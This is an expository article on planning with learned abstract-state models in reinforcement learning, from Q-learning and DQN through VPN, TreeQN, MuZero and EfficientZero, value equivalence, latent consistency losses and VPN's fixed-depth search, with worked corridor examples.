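# Planning with Learned Abstract-State Models in Reinforcement Learning

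## Choosing actions from estimates or by looking ahead

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from rewards. After each action, the environment changes and returns a numerical reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards behaviour that collects a larger total. A trained agent can choose its next action from stored estimates, usually in one pass through a neural network, or it can simulate several possible actions in a model of the environment and take the one with the best simulated outcome. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built agents that plan in a learned model that predicts rewards and total future reward without predicting what the world will look like.

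### The decision problem

The usual formal description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain all the information relevant to the future.

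In a small corridor, for example, a goal worth 1 lies one step to the agent's left and a goal worth 3 lies two steps to its right. Each goal disappears when the agent collects it, and the episode ends after a fixed number of steps. The agent's position alone is not a Markov state here, because the best move also depends on which goals remain and how many steps are left.

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment onwards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts for 0.86. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following the policy from then on. Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017)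 point out in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with only $V$ needs the transition function to work out which action leads to good states, whereas an agent with $Q$ can take the action with the largest Q-value.

The best possible policy has Q-values, written $Q^*$, that obey a rule known as the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

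Here $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states $s'$. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. In the corridor, with two steps left and $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, since the other goal is then out of reach. Going right is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, so the agent should go right even though the left goal is nearer. With four steps left, going left is better because the agent has time to take the small goal and then walk back for the large one, for a value of $1 + 0.9^3 \times 3 \approx 3.19$. Going right first still yields only 2.7.

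### Q-learning and the Deep Q-Network

The Bellman equation contains transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Q-learning replaces them with samples. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the target is $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The target uses a current estimate in place of rewards the agent has not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the process on a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 beyond the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 1 and all estimates starting at zero. The first episode sets the last cell's estimate to 1, the second raises the middle cell's to 0.9, and the third raises the first cell's to 0.81, so information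 about the reward moves back one cell per episode. If the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to $Q^*$, even if the agent acts partly at random.

A table is unworkable when the states are images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced it with a convolutional neural network, the Deep Q-Network (DQN). They tested it on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 video games that has since become the standard benchmark for agents that learn from pixels. Raw scores differ widely between games, so researchers usually convert them to human-normalised scores, where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester's score is 100 per cent, and then take the mean or median over games.

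The input to DQN is the last four frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show, for instance, which way a ball is moving. The output is one Q-value for each action. Training is ordinary regression, with the Q-learning target as the label:

$$L(w) = \left(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a) \,\right)^2$$

The network's weights are $w$, and $\bar w$ is an older copy of them. Training examples come at random from a replay memory of past steps, which breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames and lets each step be used in many updates.

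The older copy addresses a problem that tables do not have. If the same weights produce both the prediction and the target, every update also moves the target, and the network ends up "chasing its own tail", as Murphy puts it. Estimates can even diverge to infinity when an algorithm combines approximation by a network, bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one it is learning about, as DQN does. The 2013 algorithm held the previous parameters fixed in its loss function. The 2015 version of DQN made them a separate target network, a frozen copy that the training program updates only occasionally.

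A further refinement speeds up the creeping seen in the three-cell corridor. Instead of one real reward followed by an estimate, the target can contain $n$ real rewards before the estimate takes over:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{j}\, r_{t+j} \;+\; \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

This n-step return carries a distant reward back over $n$ states at once and relies less on estimates that may be wrong. However, the $n$ rewards come from actions the agent took at the time, perhaps under an older and worse policy, while the target is meant to measure the best policy. Strictly, the method is valid only when the current policy would take the same actions in between. Murphy notes that, in practice, using recent data keeps the error tolerable.

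Once trained, DQN plays by feeding the current frames through the network and taking the action with the highest output. Mnih and colleagues gave the network one output per action so that a single pass computes the Q-values of all the actions. The computation does not represent the state that an action would lead to. DQN can still give up a small reward now for a larger one later, but this foresight comes entirely from the weights learned in training. A policy that acts in one pass, without simulating what follows, is called a reactive policy. Such a policy would do perfectly well in the corridor if its estimates were right for every combination of position, remaining goals and time.

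### Looking ahead in a model

Lookahead uses a model to work out which action to take each time the agent has to choose. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. In the real corridor, an agent that steps left cannot undo the step to see what stepping right would have done, but in a model it can try both from the same state as often as it likes.

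Suppose that an agent in the corridor has two steps left, an accurate model, and value estimates that are still zero everywhere. One imagined step shows a reward of 1 on the left and nothing on the right, so the agent goes left. Two imagined steps show 1 on the left and 2.7 on the right, and the agent goes right. In general, a search to planning depth $d$ in a model without randomness picks the first action of the sequence that maximises

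$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^d V(s_d)$$

where the rewards are the model's predictions and $V(s_d)$ is the value estimate at the last imagined state. The formula looks like the n-step return, with the difference that the n-step return adds up rewards along the path the agent really took, while the search compares paths that it has not taken. Agents usually carry out only the first action, observe what happens, and search again.

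Looking further ahead can help only if the value estimates are imperfect. If $V$ were exact, one imagined step would be enough, and if $Q$ were exact, none would be needed. When the estimates are off, a deeper search replaces part of the estimate with predicted rewards, and discounting reduces the error in the rest, multiplying it by $0.9^2 = 0.81$ in the corridor. This helps only if the predicted rewards and states are accurate, and a learned model may get them wrong at any step.

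Lookahead also takes a lot of computation. Atari games offer up to 18 actions, and with all 18, a full search to depth five compares $18^5$ sequences, about 1.9 million, for one decision. Practical methods therefore limit the branching factor (the number of actions they try at each imagined state) or devote a fixed amount of computation to the branches that look most promising.

The corridor is a deterministic environment, where each action in each state has exactly one outcome. In a stochastic environment, the same action can lead to different states with different probabilities, so planning has to account for what the agent will learn as it acts. Murphy gives an example in which the agent chooses up or down, twice. Starting with down gives a reward of 20 whatever the second action is. Starting with up leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one of them, a second up gives 30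 and down gives nothing, and in the other these rewards are reversed. If the agent must fix both actions in advance, every plan that starts with up has an average reward of 15, so down looks better. If it can observe its state before making the second choice, starting with up guarantees 30. To find this better plan, a search must branch on the environment's possible responses as well as on the agent's actions, which makes the tree larger.

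How far a given depth reaches depends on what counts as a step. An option is an action that runs for several time steps, such as "walk to the next junction". If option $o$ takes $k$ steps, its Q-value is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) \,\right]$$

so a model of options has to predict the sum of rewards along the way and also how long the option lasts, since the duration sets the discount. Atari agents use a cruder device, frame-skip. The agent picks an action on every $k$-th frame, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between. Mnih and colleagues adopted it because running the emulator costs much less than choosing an action, so the agent gets through roughly $k$ times as many games in the same time. It also stretches the horizon of a search. The console draws 60 frames a second, so with $k = 4$ a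 planning depth of ten covers two thirds of a second of play.

### Planning at the moment of decision or in the background

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can plan with a model. In decision-time planning, the agent unrolls the model from its current state, computes local estimates, selects one action and usually discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses the model to generate simulated experience from states across the environment, and this experience improves a stored value function or policy. The agent can then choose actions from the stored function without searching.

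The classic example of the background style is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In its simplest form, with tables for everything, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The agent takes a real action, mostly the one with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.
2. It applies the Q-learning update to the step it has just observed.
3. It records in the model that this state and action led to this next state and reward.
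4. It draws a number of state-action pairs that it has visited before, looks up their outcomes in the model, and applies the same Q-learning update to each.

Step 4 is the planning step. It spreads the effect of one real experience through the table without further real steps, so in the three-cell corridor the reward could reach the first cell after a single episode. The policy is still reactive because it doesn't use the model to choose actions. Murphy notes that when the table model is deterministic, step 4 amounts to replaying stored steps, as DQN does with its replay memory. DQN is classed as model-free, but its memory works like a crude model that covers only steps already taken.

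Decision-time planning is slow because every move needs a search. However, it concentrates computation on the agent's current state, and the agent does not have to rely on a network's ability to generalise to that state. Background planning lets the agent act quickly, but it spends much of its computation on states that may never come up again. Agents can also combine the two, as MuZero (DeepMind, 2019) does by searching before each move and then training its networks on the search results.

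### What the model has to predict

A model can be trained to predict the next observation, which in Atari is a raw colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers. Large generative models can do this, but they are slow to sample from, and a search has to run its model many times per decision. Randomness in the environment also makes accurate prediction harder.

A model trained to minimise its average error over pixels also learns mainly to get the background right, because the background fills most of the screen. The small moving object that decides whether the player lives or dies contributes almost nothing to the error. Murphy calls this gap between the training measure and what the planner needs objective mismatch. It is a problem whenever the network is too small to capture the whole environment, which is nearly always. Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) make the same complaint in *Value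 Prediction Network* and argue that planning requires only the rewards and values of future states. The search formula supports this, since it uses only $r_1$ to $r_d$ and $V(s_d)$ rather than any image.

Not predicting images also has drawbacks. Every frame gives an image model thousands of numbers to learn from, whereas in a game with rare rewards, a model that predicts only rewards and values may go a long time with little to correct it. An image model can also be reused for a new task with a different reward, while a model of one task's rewards is tied to that task. The narrower model, however, can use any internal representation from which the right rewards and values can be computed. The network turns the observation into a vector, the abstract state, and updates that vector for each imagined action. The vector need not resemble the real state of the environment.

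## How the learned model is built and trained

The Value Prediction Network (VPN) of Oh and colleagues is a compact example of a model that works on an abstract state. Its four modules are all neural networks and are trained together.

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | observation $x$ | abstract state $s$ |
| Transition | abstract state $s$, action $a$ | next abstract state $s'$ |
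| Outcome | abstract state $s$, action $a$ | reward $r$, discount $\gamma$ |
| Value | abstract state $s$ | value $V(s)$ |

The actions in VPN can be options, which is why the outcome module predicts a discount as well as a reward. One imagined step combines the modules:

$$s' = f_{\text{trans}}(s,a), \qquad (r,\gamma) = f_{\text{out}}(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

DQN outputs each Q-value directly, whereas VPN computes it from a predicted reward, a predicted discount and the value of the next abstract state $s'$. The value module takes abstract states as input, so it can evaluate $s'$ without predicting the next observation. Feeding $s'$ back into the transition and outcome modules simulates another step, and the encoder has to run only once per decision.

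The transition module computes a change and adds it to the old state, which makes small changes easy to represent. Its first layer has separate weights for each option, so moving left and moving right can change the state vector differently.

### Training along a real sequence of actions

No part of VPN's training compares the abstract state with anything. All the feedback comes from rewards and values, in the following steps:

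1. The agent plays a short segment of $n$ real steps ($n = 10$ in the experiments). It mostly takes the action with the highest planned Q-value and occasionally a random one.
2. From the last observation of the segment, the training program runs a search with an older copy of the weights. The best Q-value that the search finds stands in for all later rewards.
3. The program works backwards through the segment, adding the observed rewards, to get a value target for each moment.
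4. It encodes one observation and unrolls the model for $k$ steps along the actions that the agent really took.
5. It compares each predicted reward with the observed one and each predicted value with its target. The errors flow back through all the transitions to the encoder, and every module changes a little.

The program repeats steps 4 and 5 from each observation in the segment. The value targets from steps 2 and 3 are

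$$R_t = r_t + \gamma_t R_{t+1} \quad (t \le n), \qquad R_{n+1} = \max_a Q^d_{\bar w}(s_{n+1}, a)$$

where $Q^d_{\bar w}$ is the Q-value from a search of depth $d$ with the older weights $\bar w$. This differs from the n-step return of ordinary Q-learning only in its last term, which comes from a search and not from a single pass through the network. Better predictions thus improve the agent's choices and the targets that it learns from. For an unroll that starts at $x_t$, with $r_t^j$, $\gamma_t^j$ and $v_t^j$ as the predictions at the $j$-th imagined step, the loss is

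$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ \left(R_{t+j} - v_t^j\right)^2 + \left(r_{t+j-1} - r_t^j\right)^2 + \left(\log_\gamma \gamma_{t+j-1} - \log_\gamma \gamma_t^j\right)^2 \right]$$

The logarithm turns a discount into a number of time steps. With a discount of 0.98 per step, options lasting five and six steps have discounts of 0.904 and 0.886, so a squared error on the raw discounts would barely penalize mistaking one for the other. On the logarithmic scale, the difference is 1. The Atari version of VPN leaves this term out because every action there lasts equally long.

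The corridor, with its small goal one step to the left and its large goal two steps to the right, is an example with $k = 2$. Five steps remain, and $\gamma$ is again 0.9. The agent goes right twice, collects 3, and then moves one step back left. The segment ends there. Two steps remain and the small goal is two cells away, so the true value of the last position is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

Suppose the older weights assign a value of 0.6 to the state one step further left. The one-step estimate for the last position is then $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. A search of depth two also includes the predicted reward for the second step left, which is 1 if the outcome module is accurate, and no reward follows it. VPN averages the two estimates for the intermediate state, 0.6 and 1, to get 0.8. The bootstrap target becomes $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, which is closer to 0.9. Working backwards gives $R_3 = 0.9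 \times 0.72 = 0.65$ and $R_2 = 3 + 0.9 \times 0.65 = 3.58$.

The program now encodes the first observation and unrolls the model along "right, right". The predictions in the table are invented.

| Imagined step | Predicted reward | Observed reward | Predicted value | Value target | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.58 | 0.04 + 0.34 |
| 2 (right) | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 + 0.02 |

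The total loss is 0.65. The reward error at step 2 could have come from the outcome module, a transition that corrupted the information about the large goal, or an encoder that failed to record it. Backpropagation adjusts all three. The second step also trains the model on its own output, which is the input it will receive during search.

This procedure is biased because it trains the model only on actions that the agent took, while a search also simulates actions that the agent avoids. For their navigation task, Oh and colleagues also trained the outcome module on a million steps collected from a random policy before training, which improved performance slightly. They did not do this for the Atari games.

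### Three other designs

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, had already trained an abstract model end to end, for prediction alone. The Predictron has no actions. It deals with an environment that runs on its own, or under a fixed policy, and estimates the value of the current state. An encoder produces the first abstract state, and a model turns each abstract state into the next one, together with an internal reward and an internal discount. Stopping after $k$ internal steps gives the estimate

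$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\left(r^2 + \gamma^2\left(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k + \gamma^k v^k\right)\dots\right)\right)$$

Training moves each estimate $g^0, g^1, \dots, g^K$ towards the actual return from the environment. No loss term compares an internal reward with a real one, so an internal step need not match a time step. In one experiment, the network had to mark the cells that a simple fixed policy would visit in a 13 by 13 maze. It built the path in order from the starting cell, often adding several moves in one internal step, although its training data contained only finished paths.

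The Predictron also learns weights that mix the estimates from different depths, so it can rely on few internal steps for an easy input and on more for a hard one. The mixed estimate can then serve as a training target for the separate ones, which lets the model train on inputs with no observed return. In tests on mazes and simulated pool, Silver and colleagues found that learning the internal rewards and discounts made predictions much more accurate than fixing the rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1, which reduces the model to an ordinary deep network.

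VPN gives up the freedom to skip over time. Each of its transitions stands for one real action, and this makes it possible to compare actions by simulating them. However, VPN uses its search tree only to choose actions and to compute targets, and the predictions that it trains come from single sequences without branches. In *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017), Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues removed this difference by making the whole tree part of the network. Their agent, TreeQN, replaces the last layers of DQN with a tree that contains every action sequence up to a fixed depth, and the gradient of the Q-learning loss flows back through all of it. The transition from an abstract state $z$ has two stages:

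$$z^{\text{env}} = z + \tanh\left(W^{\text{env}} z + b^{\text{env}}\right), \qquad z^{a} = z^{\text{env}} + \tanh\left(W^{a} z^{\text{env}}\right)$$

TreeQN predicts the next state vector in two stages. The first can capture changes that happen whatever the agent does, and the second adds the effect of action $a$. Before each transition, TreeQN rescales the vector to length 1 so that it does not grow or shrink with depth. It passes values back up the tree by taking an average weighted towards the better actions. This trains every branch, whereas a plain maximum would send gradient only along the best path.

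TreeQN thus optimises its model for the exact search it will run. This match is lost if the agent searches differently, and each training update has to compute the full tree. Farquhar and colleagues also interpret TreeQN as a model-free network whose layers are arranged as a tree. Without extra losses, predicted rewards need not equal real rewards, because only the combined Q-value at the root has a target.

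MuZero goes back to single sequences along real actions and adds a prediction of the policy. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe it with three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ is the encoder, the dynamics function $g$ combines VPN's transition and outcome modules, and the prediction function $f$ returns a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the policy prior, which steers the search towards promising moves. In Atari, $h$ takes the last 32 colour frames and the last 32 actions and compresses them into a grid of 6 by 6 cells with 256 numbers each. That is 9,216 numbers, against about 885,000 in the frames. The loss for one starting moment is

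$$L_t = c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, L_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k \to u_{t+k}) + L_{\text{value}}(v_t^k \to z_{t+k}) + L_{\text{policy}}(p_t^k \to \pi_{t+k}) \,\right]$$

with $K = 5$ imagined steps in all the experiments. Each arrow runs from a prediction to its target, and the first part is a standard penalty on large weights. The three terms in brackets have different kinds of target:

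- The reward target $u_{t+k}$ is the reward that the agent observed.
- The value target $z_{t+k}$ is an n-step return. In Atari it contains ten real rewards followed by the value that the tree search computed at that later moment. In board games it is the final result, and the reward term drops out because there are no rewards along the way.
- The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each action. If a search of 50 simulations visited three actions 30, 15 and 5 times, the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

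The policy term gives the model a training signal at every step, even when the game is far from any reward. It also trains the network to reproduce the result of a computationally heavy search in one pass. Saved search results become outdated as the network improves, so a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, searches old positions again with newer weights and uses the new policy targets in 80 per cent of its updates.

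Several details keep training stable. Values differ enormously in scale between Atari games, so MuZero compresses them and predicts a probability distribution over the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. A target of 3.7, for instance, becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. Training on these distributions with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, was more stable than using squared error on the raw numbers. MuZero also halves the gradient at the start of each application of the dynamics function $g$, which runs five times per sequence and would otherwise accumulate far more gradient than the rest of the model.

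Predicting exactly when a reward will come is harder than predicting whether it will. In the video game Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but the exact frame in which the point is lost is difficult to foresee. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced MuZero's reward predictor in their agent EfficientZero. The new predictor is a recurrent network that takes the imagined states in sequence and predicts the sum of rewards so far, which is the quantity the search uses. If it predicts a reward one frame early or late, the sum is wrong only for that frame.

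### Value equivalence

All four designs judge a model by the values it leads to, so a model can have the wrong dynamics and still reach zero loss. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong models are harmless. Their definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$, which takes any function $v$ of the state and looks one step ahead:

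$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is an action drawn from $\pi$ and $S'$ is the resulting next state. A model with its own rewards and transitions has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions of the state, $\mathcal{V}$. For this choice, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

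$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Suppose the real environment moves from some state to A or B with equal probability and no reward, while a model always moves from that state to C, also with no reward. If a function $v$ assigns 2 to A, 4 to B and 3 to C, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted value of the next state is $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ under both. If the model and environment agree everywhere else, they are value equivalent for this $v$, even though the environment never moves from that state to C. Adding a second function that is 1 at C and 0 at A and B breaks the equivalence, because its expected discounted value is 0 under the environment and 0.9 under the model.

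Each added policy or function can rule out more models. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues' bound on the number of free dimensions left in the transition probabilities is $10 \times (40 - mk)$ for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. With four policies that cover all the actions, each new function lowers the bound by 40, so ten functions bring it to zero and leave only the true model. A planner that uses few policies and functions leaves many more models to choose from, which can allow a small network to find one it can represent.

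Grimm and colleagues tested this on small problems, including a grid of four connected rooms and the game Catch. They limited the transition model's capacity and trained it either to be value equivalent or, as is conventional, to maximize the probability of the observed transitions. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and the advantage was largest when the capacity was smallest.

The definition leaves open which functions to include. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues answered this by applying the Bellman operator again and again. In the limit, the starting function no longer matters and the result is the value function of the policy. A model is properly value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if

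$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ inside the model. This condition never has to mention a function other than a value function, and it does not narrow down to the true model even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. If a lamp in the corridor flickers at random and has no effect on rewards, a model in which the lamp is always off is properly value equivalent for all policies. In the grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model with many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, and yet every policy had the same value in both.

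They also proved that a model is good enough for planning if it is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, because any policy that is optimal in the model is then also optimal in the environment. This condition is much weaker than requiring the model's dynamics to be accurate.

MuZero's training approximates this property. To show it, Grimm and colleagues simplified the loss by dropping the policy term, using squared errors, and treating the value from the search as equal to the network's own estimate:

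$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left(z_{t+k} - v_t^k\right)^2 + \left(u_{t+k} - r_t^k\right)^2$$

With a mild smoothness assumption about the value errors, they proved that for some constant $C > 0$

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_t)\right] \;\ge\; \left\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that generated the data. The right-hand side runs the model for $K$ steps under $\pi$, adds the true value at the end, and measures how far the result is from the true value at the start, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits. If the model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$, this distance is zero. Reducing the simplified MuZero loss therefore reduces an upper bound on the distance.

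The result covers only the agent's own policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Search is useful because it departs from the current policy, so its simulations can include behavior that the bound doesn't cover. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing older versions of the agent and training the model to predict their values too. On 57 Atari games with 500 million frames each, this raised the median score by a small but significant amount.

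### Whether to tie the abstract state to real observations

Value equivalence allows the imagined state to drift away from anything that the encoder would produce, but it does not follow that training should let it. Many agents add a loss that pulls the two together, which researchers describe as grounding the model or making it consistent:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left\lVert s_t^{\,j} - f_{\text{enc}}(x_{t+j}) \right\rVert^2$$

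Here $s_t^j$ is the state that the model predicts $j$ steps after $x_t$, and its target is the encoder's output for the real observation at that step. ("Latent" is another word for the abstract state.) Unlike an image loss, this loss does not require the network to generate an image of the next screen. Used alone, however, it has a useless solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector.

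Farquhar and colleagues tried two extra losses on TreeQN, one that fits the predicted rewards to the observed rewards and one of the latent form above. They varied the weight of each on the Atari game Seaquest. A moderate weight on the reward loss raised the final score, but the latent loss did not help at any weight they tried, so they kept only the reward loss for all later experiments. In informal trials, a loss on reconstructed images did not work well either.

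Their explanation is that predicted rewards are part of TreeQN's Q-value and real rewards are part of its target, so fitting one to the other directly helps the main task. The latent loss may improve the representation, but it does not teach the network any part of the target and may conflict with the main objective. However, leaving the state unconstrained made TreeQN's tree hard to read as a plan, because the action sequences that scored highest in it were often not the ones the agent went on to take.

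Ye and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with EfficientZero. Their agent had only two hours of play per game, a limit under which MuZero performed poorly. From their ablations, they attributed the failure partly to weak supervision of the model. Rewards are often rare, early value targets rest on bad estimates, and the policy targets come from a search that uses the same bad model. The encoder's output for the next observation, by contrast, gives the model at least several hundred numbers to predict after every step.

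EfficientZero avoids the useless solution by blocking the gradient on the side of the real observation, so that only the imagined state's vector moves towards the real observation's vector. It also passes both vectors through a further network before comparing them, randomly distorts the images, and applies the loss to five imagined steps. Ye and colleagues found the loss critical in most environments with high-dimensional observations and limited data. A similar loss had mixed effects in an earlier test by de Vries and colleagues, but Ye and colleagues note that this test covered only two environments with low-dimensional states.

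The two ablations differ in several respects, and no experiment isolates which one matters. The most likely explanation is the amount of information in the other losses. With plenty of play, rewards and values eventually provide enough information about what the state has to contain, and matching every component of the encoder's output uses up capacity on irrelevant detail. With two hours of play they provide too little, so even an imperfect extra signal helps. The form of the loss probably matters too, since TreeQN penalised the plain distance between the vectors, without EfficientZero's additional network. TreeQN's result also comes from a single game, so it is weak evidence against latent losses in general.

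*Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) supports the idea that the quality of the value signal is decisive. It studies Q-learning agents that learn a transition model but do not search. When the model was trained with only a latent loss, the values of imagined states were consistently off. The paper's method, VCR, feeds the imagined state and the real state into the same Q-value network and trains the model to make the two sets of Q-values agree. With this loss, differences between the two states are penalized only if they change a Q-value. VCR still includes a latent loss, because early in training the value estimates are too inaccurate to be much use for training the model.

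Agents published in 2026 mostly keep a latent loss. Three of them use it in different forms:

- Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add it to MuZero's reward, value and policy terms. Their encoder, which splits an image into separate vectors for separate objects, learns from the play of a random policy and then stays frozen. The target therefore cannot collapse, but rewards no longer influence what the encoder records.
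- *MODIP* (2026) trains a model for planning from a fixed set of recorded data. Its targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and errors late in the unroll count almost as much as early ones. The stated reason is that a planner can exploit an inaccurate model and overestimate values.
- *HaM-World* (2026) applies a latent loss to single steps and a separate one to longer unrolls. Without the single-step loss, the longer one would have to correct immediate errors and accumulated errors at once.

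*VPFlow* (2026), which learns to reach goals from recorded data, instead lets the model's imagined states differ from the encoder's, as long as the value function makes correct forecasts from them. Compared with a model that had to reproduce the encoder's states, its model had a larger latent error over a 16-step unroll but a lower value error, and it reached the goal. This is evidence that latent error is a poor measure of how useful a model is for planning, although a latent loss can still help to train one, as EfficientZero found. The model trained on values may also generalise better to unseen goals, since it does not have to copy the transitions in the data. Recorded data for goal reaching may be an unusually good source of value targets, however, because any state in a recording can serve as a goal for the steps that led to it.

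## Searching to a fixed depth and breadth

An agent with a trained model still needs a rule for choosing which action sequences to simulate and for turning the predictions into one Q-value per action. The simplest rule, which VPN uses, fixes the planning depth $d$ and the branching factor $b$ in advance.

### How VPN searches

Oh and colleagues write the search as a function that calls itself. It takes an abstract state $s$, an option $o$ and a depth $d$, and returns an estimate $Q^d(s,o)$ in five steps:

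1. Apply the model once to $s$ and $o$. This gives a reward $r$, a discount $\gamma$, the next abstract state $s'$ and its value $V(s')$.
2. If $d = 1$, return $r + \gamma V(s')$ and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the one-step Q-value of every option at $s'$ and keep the $b$ options with the highest ones.
4. Call the same function for each of these options from $s'$, with depth $d-1$.
5. Take the largest result, average it with $V(s')$, and return $r$ plus the discounted average.

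The average in step 5 gives $V(s')$ a weight of $1/d$:

$$Q^d(s,o) = r + \gamma V^d(s'), \qquad V^d(s) = \begin{cases} V(s) & \text{if } d = 1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{d} V(s) + \dfrac{d-1}{d} \max_{o} Q^{d-1}(s,o) & \text{if } d > 1 \end{cases}$$

The maximum runs over the options that survive step 3. At the real current state, the agent takes the option with the highest $Q^d$.

Step 3 saves computation, but it judges each option by one imagined step, so it can discard an option whose benefit comes later. This does no harm at the last level, where the search needs only the maximum and the best option always survives. It matters most at the root. In the code that Oh and colleagues published, the search also keeps only $b$ options at the root and gives each discarded one a Q-value of −100, so the agent cannot choose it. VPN uses $b = 4$ for the first three levels. Its navigation task, Collect, has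 only four options, so the search discards none until the fourth level. In an Atari game with all 18 actions, the search rules out 14 of them after one imagined step.

Beyond the third level, VPN follows only the best option from each state. Oh and colleagues found that this hardly affected performance.

### An average of several returns

Expanding the recursion for $d = 3$ shows what the weights do. Let $r_1, r_2, r_3$ be the predicted rewards along the best path and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ its states, with the same discount at each step. The innermost call returns $r_3 + \gamma V(s_3)$. The call above it gives half the weight to this result and half to $V(s_2)$. The outermost call gives a third to $V(s_1)$ and two thirds to everything below, which leaves a third for each of the two deeper estimates:

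$$Q^3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_1 + \gamma V(s_1)\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 V(s_2)\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 V(s_3)\right)$$

These are the one-step, two-step and three-step returns along the same path. In general, $\max Q^{d-1}$ is an average of $d-1$ estimates, so weights of $1/d$ and $(d-1)/d$ count all $d$ estimates equally.

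In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference now called NeurIPS, the second reviewer asked what the weighting in this formula meant, why it was necessary and where it came from. Oh and colleagues answer with the counting argument above in the final version of the paper. That argument explains why these weights produce a uniform average, but not why a uniform average is better than any other, and they report no experiment that compares weightings.

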